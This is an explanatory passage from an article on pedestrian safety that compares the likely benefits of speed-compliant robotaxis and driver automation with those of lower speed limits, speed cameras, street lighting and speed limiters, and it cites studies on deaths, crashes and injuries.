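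That estimate covers all road users and leaves out roads with limits of 40 mph or of 50 mph and above. It doesn't depend on how well the cars detect people or avoid crashes, so any device that made drivers keep to the limit would have the same effect.

Cars that obey the limit might also slow the drivers behind them. Campolettano and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured oncoming traffic to avoid the influence of Waymo's cars. They cite a Swedish study of vehicles with automatic speed limiters, which estimated that the speed exceeded by the fastest 15% of traffic would fall significantly once 10% of vehicles complied, but would come close to the limit only when more than 70% did. Some of that fall may come from counting the compliant vehicles themselves.

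In a 2025 Streetsblog San Francisco op-ed, Marcel Moran, a planning scholar at San José State University, argues that other drivers should follow the example of Waymo's cars, and says the cars make him less anxious on the sidewalk. He also quotes a newspaper's remark that drivers who like to speed get frustrated when they are stuck behind one. These drivers may overtake, which would recreate the "multiple threat" at crossings, where a stopped car hides a pedestrian from a driver passing it.

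Lower levels of automation do not guarantee lower speeds. IIHS researchers found that drivers more often used adaptive cruise control to go faster than they otherwise would, according to Streetsblog California's *Study* (2021). The driver chooses the speed with that feature, while a robotaxi company chooses it for its whole fleet.

### Measures that need no automation

Cities can slow traffic without waiting for new vehicles. Campolettano and colleagues summarize several studies, all of which cover every kind of road user.

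| Measure | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of 30 km/h or 20 mph | 40 European cities | 37% fewer deaths, 23% fewer collisions |
| Limit lowered from 30 to 25 mph | New York City | 39% fewer injuries, 36% fewer crashes |
| Default limits lowered by 5 mph | Downtown Seattle | 17% lower odds of an injury crash |
| Speed cameras | Review of many studies | 11–44% fewer fatal and serious injury crashes |

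The effects vary a good deal. Outside downtown Seattle, the reduction was 7% and not statistically significant. In Boston, lowering the speed limit reduced the odds of driving more than 10 mph above the new limit by 29%, but reduced the odds of exceeding it at all by only 3%.

A 20 mph speed limit, like a Level 4 system, would be used only on some roads. Over 60% of American pedestrian deaths happen on roads with limits of 40 mph or more, where a 20 mph limit is unlikely. If all the remaining roads had a 20 mph limit, and it worked as well for pedestrians as the European limits did for all road users, it would prevent less than 15% of pedestrian deaths nationally. That could be more than the 9% in the earlier Level 4 example, and it wouldn't depend on how quickly people replaced their cars.

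Better lighting could help on unlit roads, where automatic braking has so far shown no benefit. These roads account for 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes, so street lamps alone could prevent at most that share. PBIC lists lighting and crossing islands, where pedestrians can wait halfway across, among the most effective safety measures, and expects both to make pedestrians easier for automated cars to detect.

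Speed limiters could provide some of the benefits of automation in cars that people drive. Since July 2024, new vehicles in Europe have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which can warn drivers or limit their speed. In an IIHS survey of American drivers, more than 60% found a speeding alert acceptable, and about half supported a device that would keep them from exceeding the limit. Slower driving, like better automatic brakes, would leave fewer deaths for automation to prevent.

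Some advocates worry that the promise of automation distracts from this work. Writing for a San Diego climate group, Hatlestad (2026) argues in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that robotaxis won't solve the dangers of car dependence, and calls for safer streets and better transit. Even Combs and colleagues, who set a high upper limit on the deaths automation could prevent, wrote that other safety measures were "still critical" in the near term.

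A city can allow robotaxis and lower its speed limits at the same time, so the objection applies only where officials postpone one because they expect the other. If annual deaths stayed at the 2024 level, a ten-year delay in measures that would prevent 10% of American pedestrian deaths would result in about 7,000 more deaths.
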